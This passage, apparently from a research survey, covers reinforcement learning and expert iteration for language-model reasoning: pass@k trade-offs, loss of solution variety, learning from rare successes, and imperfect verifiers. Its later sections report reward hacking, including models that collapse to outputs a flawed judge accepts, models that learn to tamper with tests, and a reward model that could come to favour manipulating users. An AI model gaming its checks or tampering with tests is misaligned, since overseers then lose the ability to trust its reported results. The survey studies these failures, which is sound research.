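The first 150 steps more than doubled single-sample accuracy on held-out problems and barely changed pass@256. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy on the training problems rose by 16.4 points, but held-out accuracy rose by only 3.2 points and held-out pass@256 fell by 4.4. Much of the drop in pass@256 therefore came while the model was overfitting to its 2,000 training problems. Training does not always lower pass@256. In a comparison of six policy-gradient algorithms, held-out pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model.

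The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models solved. The base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model to 23. Guessing was a bigger problem on the AIME, where the base model gave a sound solution to five of six such problems and the trained model to four.

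These experiments all used policy-gradient training, but the argument also applies to expert iteration, because both methods need the model to produce a correct sample before they can reinforce it. Distillation from a stronger model does not have this limit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested.

### Longer training

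The main reply was NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), also from 2025. According to the summary in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), its position is that abilities need longer training to develop fully, and that a model trained for long enough can reach kinds of solution that its base model did not.

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) tested the ProRL models independently in *MATH-Beyond*. They collected school-level competition problems that open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, then gave each trained model the same number of attempts at the problems its own base model had failed. The first ProRL model solved 7.8% of 115 such problems, and a second version with more training solved 9.6%, or two more problems. Skywork-OR1, whose training encouraged more varied sampling, solved 21% of the 99 problems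 its base model had failed. Two Qwen3 models distilled from a stronger teacher solved 59% and 66% of the problems their base models had failed, although their training also differed in other ways.

Even the small gains may overstate what reinforcement learning added. A problem that a model solves once in 2,000 attempts has a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,024 attempts. The same model then has a 40% chance of solving it in another 1,024 attempts, even if it has learned nothing. A fair comparison therefore requires a second set of attempts from the base model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise researchers who use the benchmark to measure the base model again before training.

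*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning but right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and a single sample was right 23.5% of the time, so training had made existing solutions more likely. But in a run that seemed to have plateaued, another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Formatting changed early and reasoning improved more slowly, so a flat stretch in the training curve is weak evidence that a model has reached its limit.

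### Reading pass@1 and pass@k together

At large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on problems with low success rates, since the model is nearly certain to solve the others at least once. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.2%. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 70%. The trained model can still solve the second problem, but only a tenth as often.

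This hurts anyone who can draw and check hundreds of samples, and it also hurts the next round of expert iteration. The trained model is still much better for someone who wants one answer and can't check it.

A rise in pass@1 with flat pass@k is good evidence that training made existing solutions more likely, but weaker evidence that it taught nothing new. Many base models already solve nearly every problem on the standard tests at large k (Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH500), which leaves little room for pass@k to improve. The choice of k is also arbitrary. Raising the success rate on a problem from one in a million to 1% would look like a new ability at pass@256, but raising it from 1% to 90% would barely change the score.

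The base model's score also depends on how well it follows the test format. In the Llama experiments without human solutions, expert iteration raised the 13-billion-parameter model's pass@96 on GSM8K from 27% to 83%. A model fine-tuned on human solutions scored 84%, so much of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected form rather than from greater ability.

More reliable steps can also make longer problems solvable. If each step independently has a 70% chance of success, a 20-step solution succeeds 0.08% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, it succeeds 36% of the time. Pass@256 rises from about 18% to nearly 100%, though the model has learned no new kind of step. A similar effect may explain why, in *Echo Chamber*, PPO on GSM8K alone raised one 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems from 33.4% to 43.8%. On recent AIME problems, the 1-billion-parameter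 models' single-answer accuracy hardly improved, but their pass@64 rose.

### Loss of variety

Havrilla and colleagues measured variety during expert iteration by counting distinct texts and distinct sequences of calculations. Both counts rose over the first two rounds, when accuracy also rose most. The number of distinct calculation sequences then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy rose slowly. By the fourth round, nearly every sample from the larger model was worded differently, but the number of distinct calculation sequences had fallen since the second round, which counting texts alone would not have revealed.

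Policy-gradient training can lose variety faster than expert iteration, and a simplified case helps show why. Suppose a model has three possible outputs: a common correct solution with probability 30%, a rare correct one with probability 3%, and a wrong answer with probability 67%. After one round of expert iteration, a model that fits the filtered data exactly gives the two correct solutions probabilities of 91% and 9%, so their ratio is still ten to one.

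Yao and colleagues derive the expected policy-gradient update. Let z(v) be the model's raw score for output v, which the softmax function converts into a probability π(v). If r(v) is the reward and b the current average reward, the update simplifies to

```
change in z(v)  ∝  π(v) · (r(v) − b)
```

Both correct solutions have the same r(v) − b, but the common one is ten times as probable, so its update is ten times as large. If training follows this rule until 99% of outputs are correct, the common solution ends at about 98% and the rare one at about 0.8%, which is lower than where it started. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the speed of training but not these final probabilities.

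In real training, expert iteration can lose the rare solution by chance, since 32 samples will contain no copy of it 38% of the time. But removing duplicates gives more weight to rare solutions that do get sampled, because a solution that appears once then counts as much as one that appears ten times.

Yao and colleagues argue that longer training can reverse the narrowing if the rare option is better than the common one. Once the common option dominates, the average reward is close to that option's reward, so only a better option scores above average. This can happen for individual steps even when rewards are only 0 or 1, since one step may lead to a correct answer more often than another. But the model must still sample the better option occasionally, and the factor π(v) slows its early growth. They propose training only on below-average samples, which lowers the probability of failures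 without directly reinforcing successes. In their tests, this achieved competitive accuracy and kept most of the base model's variety.

Evidence on other remedies is mixed. Yue and colleagues got a higher pass@128 by drawing 32 samples per problem during training instead of 8, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept pass@64 stable with little loss of single-answer accuracy. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, however, a small penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k.

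## Training when correct answers or labelled problems are rare

In most of the experiments so far, the starting model could already solve a fair share of its training problems, and thousands of problems had known answers. Even accurate supervision can provide little training signal if the model almost never succeeds, if only a few problems have known answers, or if the verifier checks only the final answer.

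### How rare is too rare

The chance of at least one success in K samples, 1 − (1 − p)^K, becomes very small when the success rate p is low enough. Havrilla and colleagues drew 96 samples per question. With that many, a set of 10,000 equally hard problems would give:

| Success rate p | Chance of a success in 96 samples | Problems solved out of 10,000 | Samples for a 95% chance on one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
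| 1% | 62% | about 6,190 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 9% | about 916 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 96 | about 30,000 |

If each sample has a 0.1% chance of being correct, 96 samples on one problem will probably all be wrong. But drawing 96 samples for each of 10,000 such problems would solve about 916 of them, which is enough for a first round of fine-tuning. Drawing all 960,000 samples on one problem would produce about as many correct samples, but they would all solve the same problem, often in the same way.

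If training on the 916 solutions tripled the success rate on the remaining problems, the next round would solve about 25% of them. Training raises the success rate only if the problems have something in common. If each one needs its own trick, the rate stays at 0.1% and the next round solves another 9%. The verifier must also be very strict, because if it passed one wrong sample in every thousand, half the training data would be wrong.

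If the model never produces a correct answer (p = 0), the filter keeps nothing, however many samples the model draws. Policy-gradient training has the same problem. In GRPO, if every sample in a group fails, the average reward is zero and no sample is above or below it. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that most existing reinforcement-learning methods for language models provably fail to learn from questions that the model always gets wrong or always gets right. The same limit applies to a model that has an ability but consistently withholds it, because the filter then has nothing to keep.

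### Problems of graded difficulty

Board-game programs avoid this problem through self-play, because an opponent of equal strength is never impossibly hard to beat. A theorem prover has no opponent, only a list of statements, and some of them may be far too hard. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) proposed giving the prover statements of widely varying difficulty, without proofs. The prover proves the easy ones and trains on those proofs, which should help it prove slightly harder ones.

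The model had 774 million parameters and wrote proofs in Lean. It suggested single proof steps, which a search program used to extend the most promising partial proofs. After each round, the researchers fine-tuned the starting model on all the distinct proof steps found so far, together with human-written ones. The model also learned to estimate how much of a proof remained, with goals that the search had visited but not proved as negative examples. This estimate guided the search.

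For a controlled test, a program generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones such as Cauchy–Schwarz, with 800 at each depth from zero to six. The model was given proofs for only 100 easy statements of this kind. Expert iteration eventually proved six of the deepest inequalities, while a control that kept searching without retraining the model proved none.

Six out of 800 is a small number, but the result is useful evidence in the debate over whether training adds abilities. In the control, more searching with the original model failed on every inequality at that depth, while the retrained models proved some without being shown a proof of comparable difficulty. A much longer search with the original model might still have found a proof, so the result doesn't show that the starting success rate was exactly zero.

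The gains on competition problems were smaller. Polu and colleagues translated 327 textbook and competition exercises into Lean by hand, and the model had proved 100 of them by the end of training. They suspect the set had too few problems at some difficulty levels to prepare the model for the next. On the miniF2F test problems, pass@64 was 33.6% before expert iteration, 35.2% after eight rounds on theorems from Lean's mathematical library, and 36.6% when the rounds also included the inequalities and the exercises. The model could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning.

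The more recent Lean systems described earlier get enough successes in other ways. ProofOptimizer starts from valid proofs, and *Compile to Compress* repairs rejected ones.

### Relabelling failed programs

STaR handled failed problems by showing the model the right answer. *CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) instead kept the failed output and changed the question. It used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A 220-million-parameter model tried to write a short program that carries out the rule.

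CodeIt turns failed programs into training data by replacing a puzzle's target outputs with the outputs the program produced. For example, if a puzzle calls for the mirror image of a grid and the model writes a program that rotates it instead, that program is a correct solution to a puzzle that calls for a rotation. Every program that runs within the time limit therefore becomes a training example of what its code does. To keep training from drifting away from the real puzzles, CodeIt more often samples programs that reproduced more of the original target outputs.

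Butt and colleagues ran 100 rounds on 400 puzzles and compared CodeIt with versions that lacked one of its parts:

| Version | Puzzles solved by any program collected | Puzzles solved by the model's latest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Full CodeIt | 59 | 49 |
| Correct programs only, no relabelling | 42 | 24 |
| Relabelling without priority for near-misses | 58 | 38 |

The version that kept only correct programs, which is ordinary expert iteration, improved early but stalled after about 30 rounds. Its total of 42 was no better than that of a baseline that made random changes to the human-written programs without any learning. Relabelling roughly doubled what the model itself could solve. Giving priority to near-misses hardly changed the total, but without it the model's own score fell, probably because the model forgot useful programs it had written earlier.

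Relabelling works here because running a program shows exactly what it computes, so the new label is always correct. A wrong answer to a history question or to most word problems doesn't come with another question that it answers correctly. CodeIt also had plenty of help before the first round, from human-written programs for 400 other puzzles and a programming language designed for ARC.

### Generated stepping stones

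A model that can't solve a hard calculus problem may still be able to write an easy exercise on the chain rule. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, tested whether such exercises could help. They collected competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had failed in all 128 attempts, and set half of them aside for testing. Then they made two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, and trained them as follows:

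1. The teacher writes sets of 64 mathematics problems with answers. The hard problems are not in its prompt.
2. Copies of the student train briefly on each set with reinforcement learning.
3. The teacher's reward for a set is the student's improvement on a sample of the hard training problems.
4. When the average improvement passes a threshold, the best set joins a permanent collection, and a student trained on it becomes the new starting point.

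They then trained fresh students on the 128 to 256 collected problems together with the hard ones. The table gives results on the hard problems kept for testing, which come from MATH and HARP, another set of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 | HARP, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 0.5% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard and generated problems | 1.7% | 18.9% | 12.3% |
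| Hard problems and 128 ordinary MATH problems | 2.1% | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Hard problems and 6,750 ordinary MATH problems | 2.7% | 22.0% | 16.2% |

Training on the hard problems alone achieved little, and drawing four times as many samples for each raised pass@32 on MATH to only 12.4%. The generated problems raised it from 9.6% to 18.9%, or from about 35 to 68 of the 360 test problems, though results varied a lot between runs. Single-sample accuracy stayed below 2%.

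The untrained model had failed each of these problems 128 times, but its 7.5% shows that it could solve some of them with 32 new samples. As with the problems in *MATH-Beyond*, zero observed successes often means that the success rate is too low to show up in the samples. The experiment is therefore good evidence about problems the model solves very rarely, but much weaker evidence about problems it cannot solve.

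Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the teacher's collected problems, and it judged about two-thirds well posed but only a third correctly answered. Another teacher, rewarded for writing moderately difficult problems, gave correct answers 55% of the time, but its problems were much less varied, and students trained on them reached only 14.1% on MATH. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers for a model that is stuck. All the training used policy gradients, so it remains open whether expert iteration would work with so many wrong answers. Its filter would accept only solutions that match the teacher's answers, even when those answers are wrong.

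The method also needs a lot of compute, as each run takes 32 data-centre GPUs for 48 to 60 hours. Training on 128 ordinary exercises worked about as well on these problems. A developer who has easier problems should probably use those first. Generated problems make more sense in fields where nobody has written any.

AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, also generates its own practice problems. According to Sundaram and colleagues, a language model writes variations of the theorem AlphaProof is trying to prove, and the prover trains on them before returning to the original. LADDER, covered later, has a model repeatedly simplify a problem until the model can solve it.

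### Partial solutions and partial credit

Supplying part of the solution also makes a hard problem easier. In the earlier example of a 20-step solution with a 70% chance of success at each step, only 0.08% of samples succeeded. If the first 15 steps are given, the success rate rises to 17%, which is plenty for expert iteration. Once the model has learned the last five steps, training can start five steps earlier. If training has raised its success rate on each of those last five steps to 95%, it will complete the final ten steps 13% of the time, compared with 2.8% without that training.

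The experimental evidence for hints is weaker than the arithmetic. Hints did not help in Havrilla and colleagues' PPO experiment, but their model already solved about 40% of test questions with a single answer. Correct samples were not rare, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case where hints should matter most. Hints also require someone to have already solved at least part of the problem.

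A verifier that gives graded scores is enough to award partial credit. A program that passes seven of ten tests can score higher than one that passes none, and Sundaram and colleagues cite recent work that uses such scores to learn from hard coding problems. This works only if the tests include some that a partly correct program can pass. In mathematics, a wrong final answer usually doesn't show how much of the reasoning was right.

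### Very few labelled problems

Sometimes the model succeeds often enough to learn from, but only a few problems come with answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO on a single problem, repeated to fill each batch. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average across six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%.

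The problem asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, and the base model could already do nearly all of it. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key says 12.8. Before training, 57.8% of samples gave 12.7 and 6.3% gave 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong answer that the model produced only occasionally. Training on any one of many other problems alone worked nearly as well. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned any reward, as expected from the sampling arithmetic.

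A single labelled problem can provide a lot of feedback. Each training step scored 1,024 samples, for a total of about 1.4 million before the model began to overfit. Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within the first 100 steps, but the average test score rose another 3.4 points over the next 1,440 steps. Eventually the model's reasoning on the training problem became a mix of correct working and multilingual gibberish, though its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

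Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning to present answers in the expected format. In the paper's conference version, Wang and colleagues report that only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH500, and 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained on average, go beyond format correction. This fits an earlier result, in which training that rewarded only varied output, regardless of correctness, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. Training on one example still matched training on the full set of 1,209 problems, but format also explains a large part of the full set's gain, and a single example can teach format.

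Wang and colleagues used GRPO and PPO, both policy-gradient methods, so their results do not show that expert iteration can learn from one example. There are two reasons to expect it to do worse. First, with a cap of ten distinct solutions per problem, one problem supplies at most ten training texts per round. Second, when every sample is correct, the filter removes nothing, so training on the samples would, on average, leave the policy unchanged. GRPO also gets no signal from a group in which every sample is correct, but it still learns from the occasional failure, and Wang and colleagues also gave a separate bonus for varied output. The closest evidence for expert iteration comes from a much larger set, the 1,000 questions on which Singh and colleagues got a large gain in one round.

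### When only the final answer is judged

Checking only final answers against an answer key accepts some faulty reasoning, which matters more when success is rare. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through a lucky mistake in 1% of its samples. These samples make up about 1% of the accepted data if the model also solves the problem properly 80% of the time, but a third if it does so only 2% of the time.

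Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One version was trained on human-written, step-by-step solutions. Another was trained by expert iteration using only the final answers, starting from the base model with five worked examples in its prompt. People then read solutions with correct final answers from each version and marked the first serious mistake, if any.

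The experiments also used two reward models, which score a solution after every step. The outcome model learned from final answers alone, by predicting whether a solution would be correct. The step model learned from people's judgements of whether the steps so far were right. Each system sampled 96 solutions to each problem and chose one, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model.

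| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Expert iteration on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Expert iteration on final answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
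| Expert iteration with the outcome model | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration with the outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration with the step model | Step model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

On final answers, expert iteration with an answer key came within about a point of training on full human solutions, using only a few tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. But 19.8% of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 11.4% for training on full human solutions. In one example, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still arrived at the right number of masks. These error rates are noisy. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if it counts when either did. Expert iteration was worse under both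 rules.

When expert iteration followed training on human solutions, the filter did much less harm. Wrong final answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, and faulty reasoning rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference well within the noise. How the starting model reasons seems to matter a great deal, because a model that already reasons properly produces mostly sound solutions for the filter to keep.

Step labels can also change how the loop finds better answers. Uesato and colleagues had the policy write 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one the step model scored highest, and continued from there. They then trained the policy on the finished solutions. This is closer to the tree search used in Hex than to filtering whole answers, because the search can drop a bad step before the policy builds on it.

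The outcome model did about as well as the step model, both for choosing solutions and for training, even though people had provided 9,856 step labels for the step model. The comparison probably favours the step model, which started from the outcome model's parameters and so benefited from both kinds of label.

One explanation is that the outcome model had learned to judge steps by itself. Its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the correct answer and check the solution against it. If so, using the outcome model instead of the answer key filters out some solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Making this change during expert iteration cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to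 5.5% with no extra human labels.

They warn that this may not carry over to other fields. In mathematics, bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer, so checking for sound steps helps a model predict which answers are correct. Where bad conduct improves the outcome, the same training would favour it. For instance, an assistant that manipulates its users may earn higher satisfaction ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to reward manipulation. Judging each action separately removes some of that incentive, but only if people can tell which actions are good, and for harder tasks they may need help from AI systems.

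## Training when the labels are unreliable

About two-thirds of the generated answers in Sundaram and colleagues' experiment were wrong, yet the problems still helped the student models. An imperfect verifier creates a milder version of the same problem, because it accepts some wrong samples and the next model learns to imitate them. The damage depends on how often the verifier errs, and even more on whether the model can learn to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts.

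### Independent errors

Let p be the model's success rate on a problem. The verifier accepts a correct sample with probability t, the true-accept rate, and a wrong one with probability f, the false-accept rate. Suppose that each verdict is a separate chance event, so the verifier might accept a wrong answer once and reject the identical answer the next time. Of all the samples drawn, the filter then keeps a share pt that is correct and a share (1 − p)f that is wrong. If fine-tuning matches the kept samples exactly, the new success rate p′ is the correct part of what remains:

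```
p′            =  p·t / ( p·t + (1 − p)·f )
p′ / (1 − p′) =  p / (1 − p)  ·  t / f
```

The second line gives the odds of a correct output, and each round multiplies them by t/f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the factor is nine. A model that starts with 20% accuracy has odds of 1 to 4, which become 2.25 to 1 after one round (69% accuracy) and 20.25 to 1 after two (95%). If t = f, accuracy stays the same, and if f is larger than t, every round lowers it. Checking each sample twice and keeping only those that pass both times would reach 95% in one round, because two independent verdicts multiply the odds by t²/f².

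In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that random errors scale the expected policy-gradient signal by t − f, where t is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts and f is the share of incorrect answers it accepts. The accuracy of the samples kept in expert iteration depends instead on the ratio t/f. A strict verifier with t = 0.35 and f = 0.05 and a lenient one with t = 0.95 and f = 0.65 both have a difference of 0.3, but one idealised round of expert iteration raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 64% with the strict verifier and to only 27% with the lenient one. The strict verifier needs more sampling because it keeps 11% of the samples, while the lenient one keeps 71%.

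Strictness seems to help policy-gradient training too. Gupta and Joshi summarise code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues in which a model trained with t − f = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most label errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. A model trained without label errors scored 20.8.

### Errors that repeat

Most verifiers are programs that always return the same result for the same text. A second round therefore can't repeat the first round's gain, because every remaining output has already passed. With the rates from the first example, accuracy would reach 69% and stay there.

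It can also fall. Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs are correct, and the verifier accepts these 90% of the time. Another 5% are wrong in a way that the verifier always accepts, and it always rejects the remaining 75%. After n rounds, the correct outputs are in proportion to 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ and the accepted wrong ones to 0.05:

| Rounds | Correct outputs | Outputs the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
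| 0 | 20% | 23% |
| 1 | 78% | 92% |
| 5 | 70% | 93% |
| 10 | 58% | 94% |
| 14 | 48% | 95% |
| 20 | 33% | 97% |

This verifier initially looks better than the one in the first example because it accepts only 6% of wrong outputs instead of 10%. But the first round removes every wrong output it can catch. From then on, its false-accept rate on the model's outputs is 100%, t/f is 0.9, and each round reduces the odds of a correct output by a tenth. The acceptance rate keeps rising, so a developer who tracks only that number would wrongly conclude that the model is improving.

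The figures in both examples assume that fine-tuning matches the kept samples exactly, that the model never produces an output it didn't produce at the start, and that training on one problem doesn't affect another. None of these assumptions holds in real training. Inexact fitting slows both the gain and the decline. New outputs may be better solutions or new ways to fool the verifier. Transfer between problems can spread a sound method, but it can also spread a trick, such as a phrase that triggers acceptance.

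The decline is slow enough to miss in a short run. Accuracy in the example is still 74% after three rounds, and most of the expert-iteration runs described earlier stopped after two to four. Policy-gradient training updates the model it samples from far more often, so wrong answers that are accepted as correct have more chances to dominate the model's outputs.

### What imperfect verifiers do to training

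*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) argues that real verifiers mostly make systematic errors. The direction of these errors depends on what the verifier checks. Rule-based answer checkers tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. For the judge, t/f is about 2.5, so one idealised round would raise a model's accuracy from 20% to only 38%.

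Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In PPO experiments by Lv and colleagues, also covered in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. The low starting score probably reflects the answer format, so part of the gain probably came from learning that format. With half the rewards flipped, the model didn't learn, as expected when t = f. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, which the formula doesn't predict.

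*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately built systematic errors into a checker for arithmetic tasks. The survey reports that when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that the checker accepted only half the time did no such harm, because the model never learned to exploit it. This fits the odds calculation, in which a wrong output takes over only if the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts correct ones.

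Natural verifiers have similar exploitable flaws. With one language-model judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. With another, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Expert iteration has some accidental protection against the crudest of these tricks, because removing duplicates leaves at most one empty output per problem. This would not stop a trick that works with varied text.

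A verifier's error rates can change even when the verifier doesn't, so accuracy measured once, before training, is a poor guide to later rounds. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that judges answers without a reference, whose false-accept rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers got stronger. That measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning, so it is only suggestive, but the rate in the example rose in the same way, from 6% to 100%.

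A model can learn to cheat from supervised data that another model produced. This matters for expert iteration, which trains on the outputs that the verifier accepted. The survey reports that Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on solutions of which only 1.2% tampered with the tests. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began tampering within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without such examples also learned to tamper, so the examples may not have made tampering more common, but the true performance of those two only levelled off.

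Several remedies help against one kind of label error but not another. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the policy gradient for a verifier's error rates. One version needs only the false-rejection rate, which they estimate during training by sending some rejected answers to a second verifier. With real verifiers, the correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward. According to the survey, it failed on wrong labels copied from the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates. Occasional use of a fully reliable verifier helps against more kinds of error, but in the arithmetic experiments, preventing collapse required using one in every two training steps.

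### Wrong answer keys

An answer key can be wrong, and the hardest errors to detect are those the model would make anyway. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested this case by replacing the correct answers to some training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer, so that this answer earned full reward and a correct one earned nothing. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO, mostly on 2,048 mathematics, science or graph-puzzle problems.

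With up to 30% of the answers in the answer key replaced, most models did about as well on test problems as with a clean key. The Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even with 70% replaced. The Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse when 50% or more were replaced.

In the idealised calculation, accuracy on the corrupted problems would fall to zero and the others would be unaffected, so test performance must depend on how much of what the model learns transfers to new problems. Plausibly, the wrong answers have little in common, whereas the methods that solve the remaining problems apply widely. A model that memorises each answer separately does not benefit from this difference. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was almost the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

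Rahman and colleagues then looked for what separated the models. Many of Llama's correct answers in mathematics followed from reasoning that did not support them, as judged by another language model. Variety did not explain the difference, since Llama's samples were more varied than Qwen's. To test whether the unsupported reasoning was the cause, they trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. That model improved even with 70% of the answers wrong. Fine-tuning on explicit reasoning without the extra mathematical text brought no meaningful gain at that level of error. The starting model mattered in much the same way in Uesato and colleagues' experiment, where the filter did little harm to a model that already reasoned soundly.

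Even models that do well with wrong labels lose some accuracy. Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments by Zhu and colleagues with the same kind of wrong labels, in which average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. A drop of only 9.8 points with no correct labels suggests that much of the improvement from training has little to do with the labels.

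### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues tested an extreme case of unreliable labels. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding format alone or wrong answers also produced large gains. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen gained much less on the 2025 AIME.

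In idealised expert iteration, a random filter should not improve the model. It accepts correct and wrong samples at the same rate (t = f), so the kept samples have the same distribution as the model's own outputs. With few samples, the mix of answers to each problem will drift by chance, but the average success rate should not change. In practice, sampling at a temperature below 1 could still produce a gain, because it favours outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, and those may be correct more often. A developer might also discard samples with no readable answer, which could produce a gain by teaching the model the answer format.

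The plain policy gradient shouldn't improve the model either, because a random reward is above average as often for a bad output as for a good one, so the expected update is zero. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for an explanation in clipping, the part of the update rule that PPO and GRPO use to keep each update small. If the clipping threshold ε is 0.2, a reward can't further raise the probability of a token that has already risen by more than 20% since sampling, and a penalty can't further lower one that has fallen by more than 20%. Updates in the opposite direction are still allowed.

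These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with probability 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because probabilities stop at 1, so only the lower limit can apply to it, and that limit favours an increase. A token with probability 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12. Random rewards with clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Strengthening that habit would raise accuracy if such reasoning is right more often than the model's other reasoning. Expert iteration doesn't use clipping, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect gains from a random filter.

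Others dispute the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that when rewards are random, clipped updates mainly change how random the model's output is and don't use any information in the reward. Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

A more damaging objection is that the test problems may have been in Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random and wrong rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score or lowered it. According to the survey, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly or almost exactly when given the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a new benchmark that could not have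 been in the models' training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies Qwen's internal layers and argues that spurious rewards activate memorised answers.

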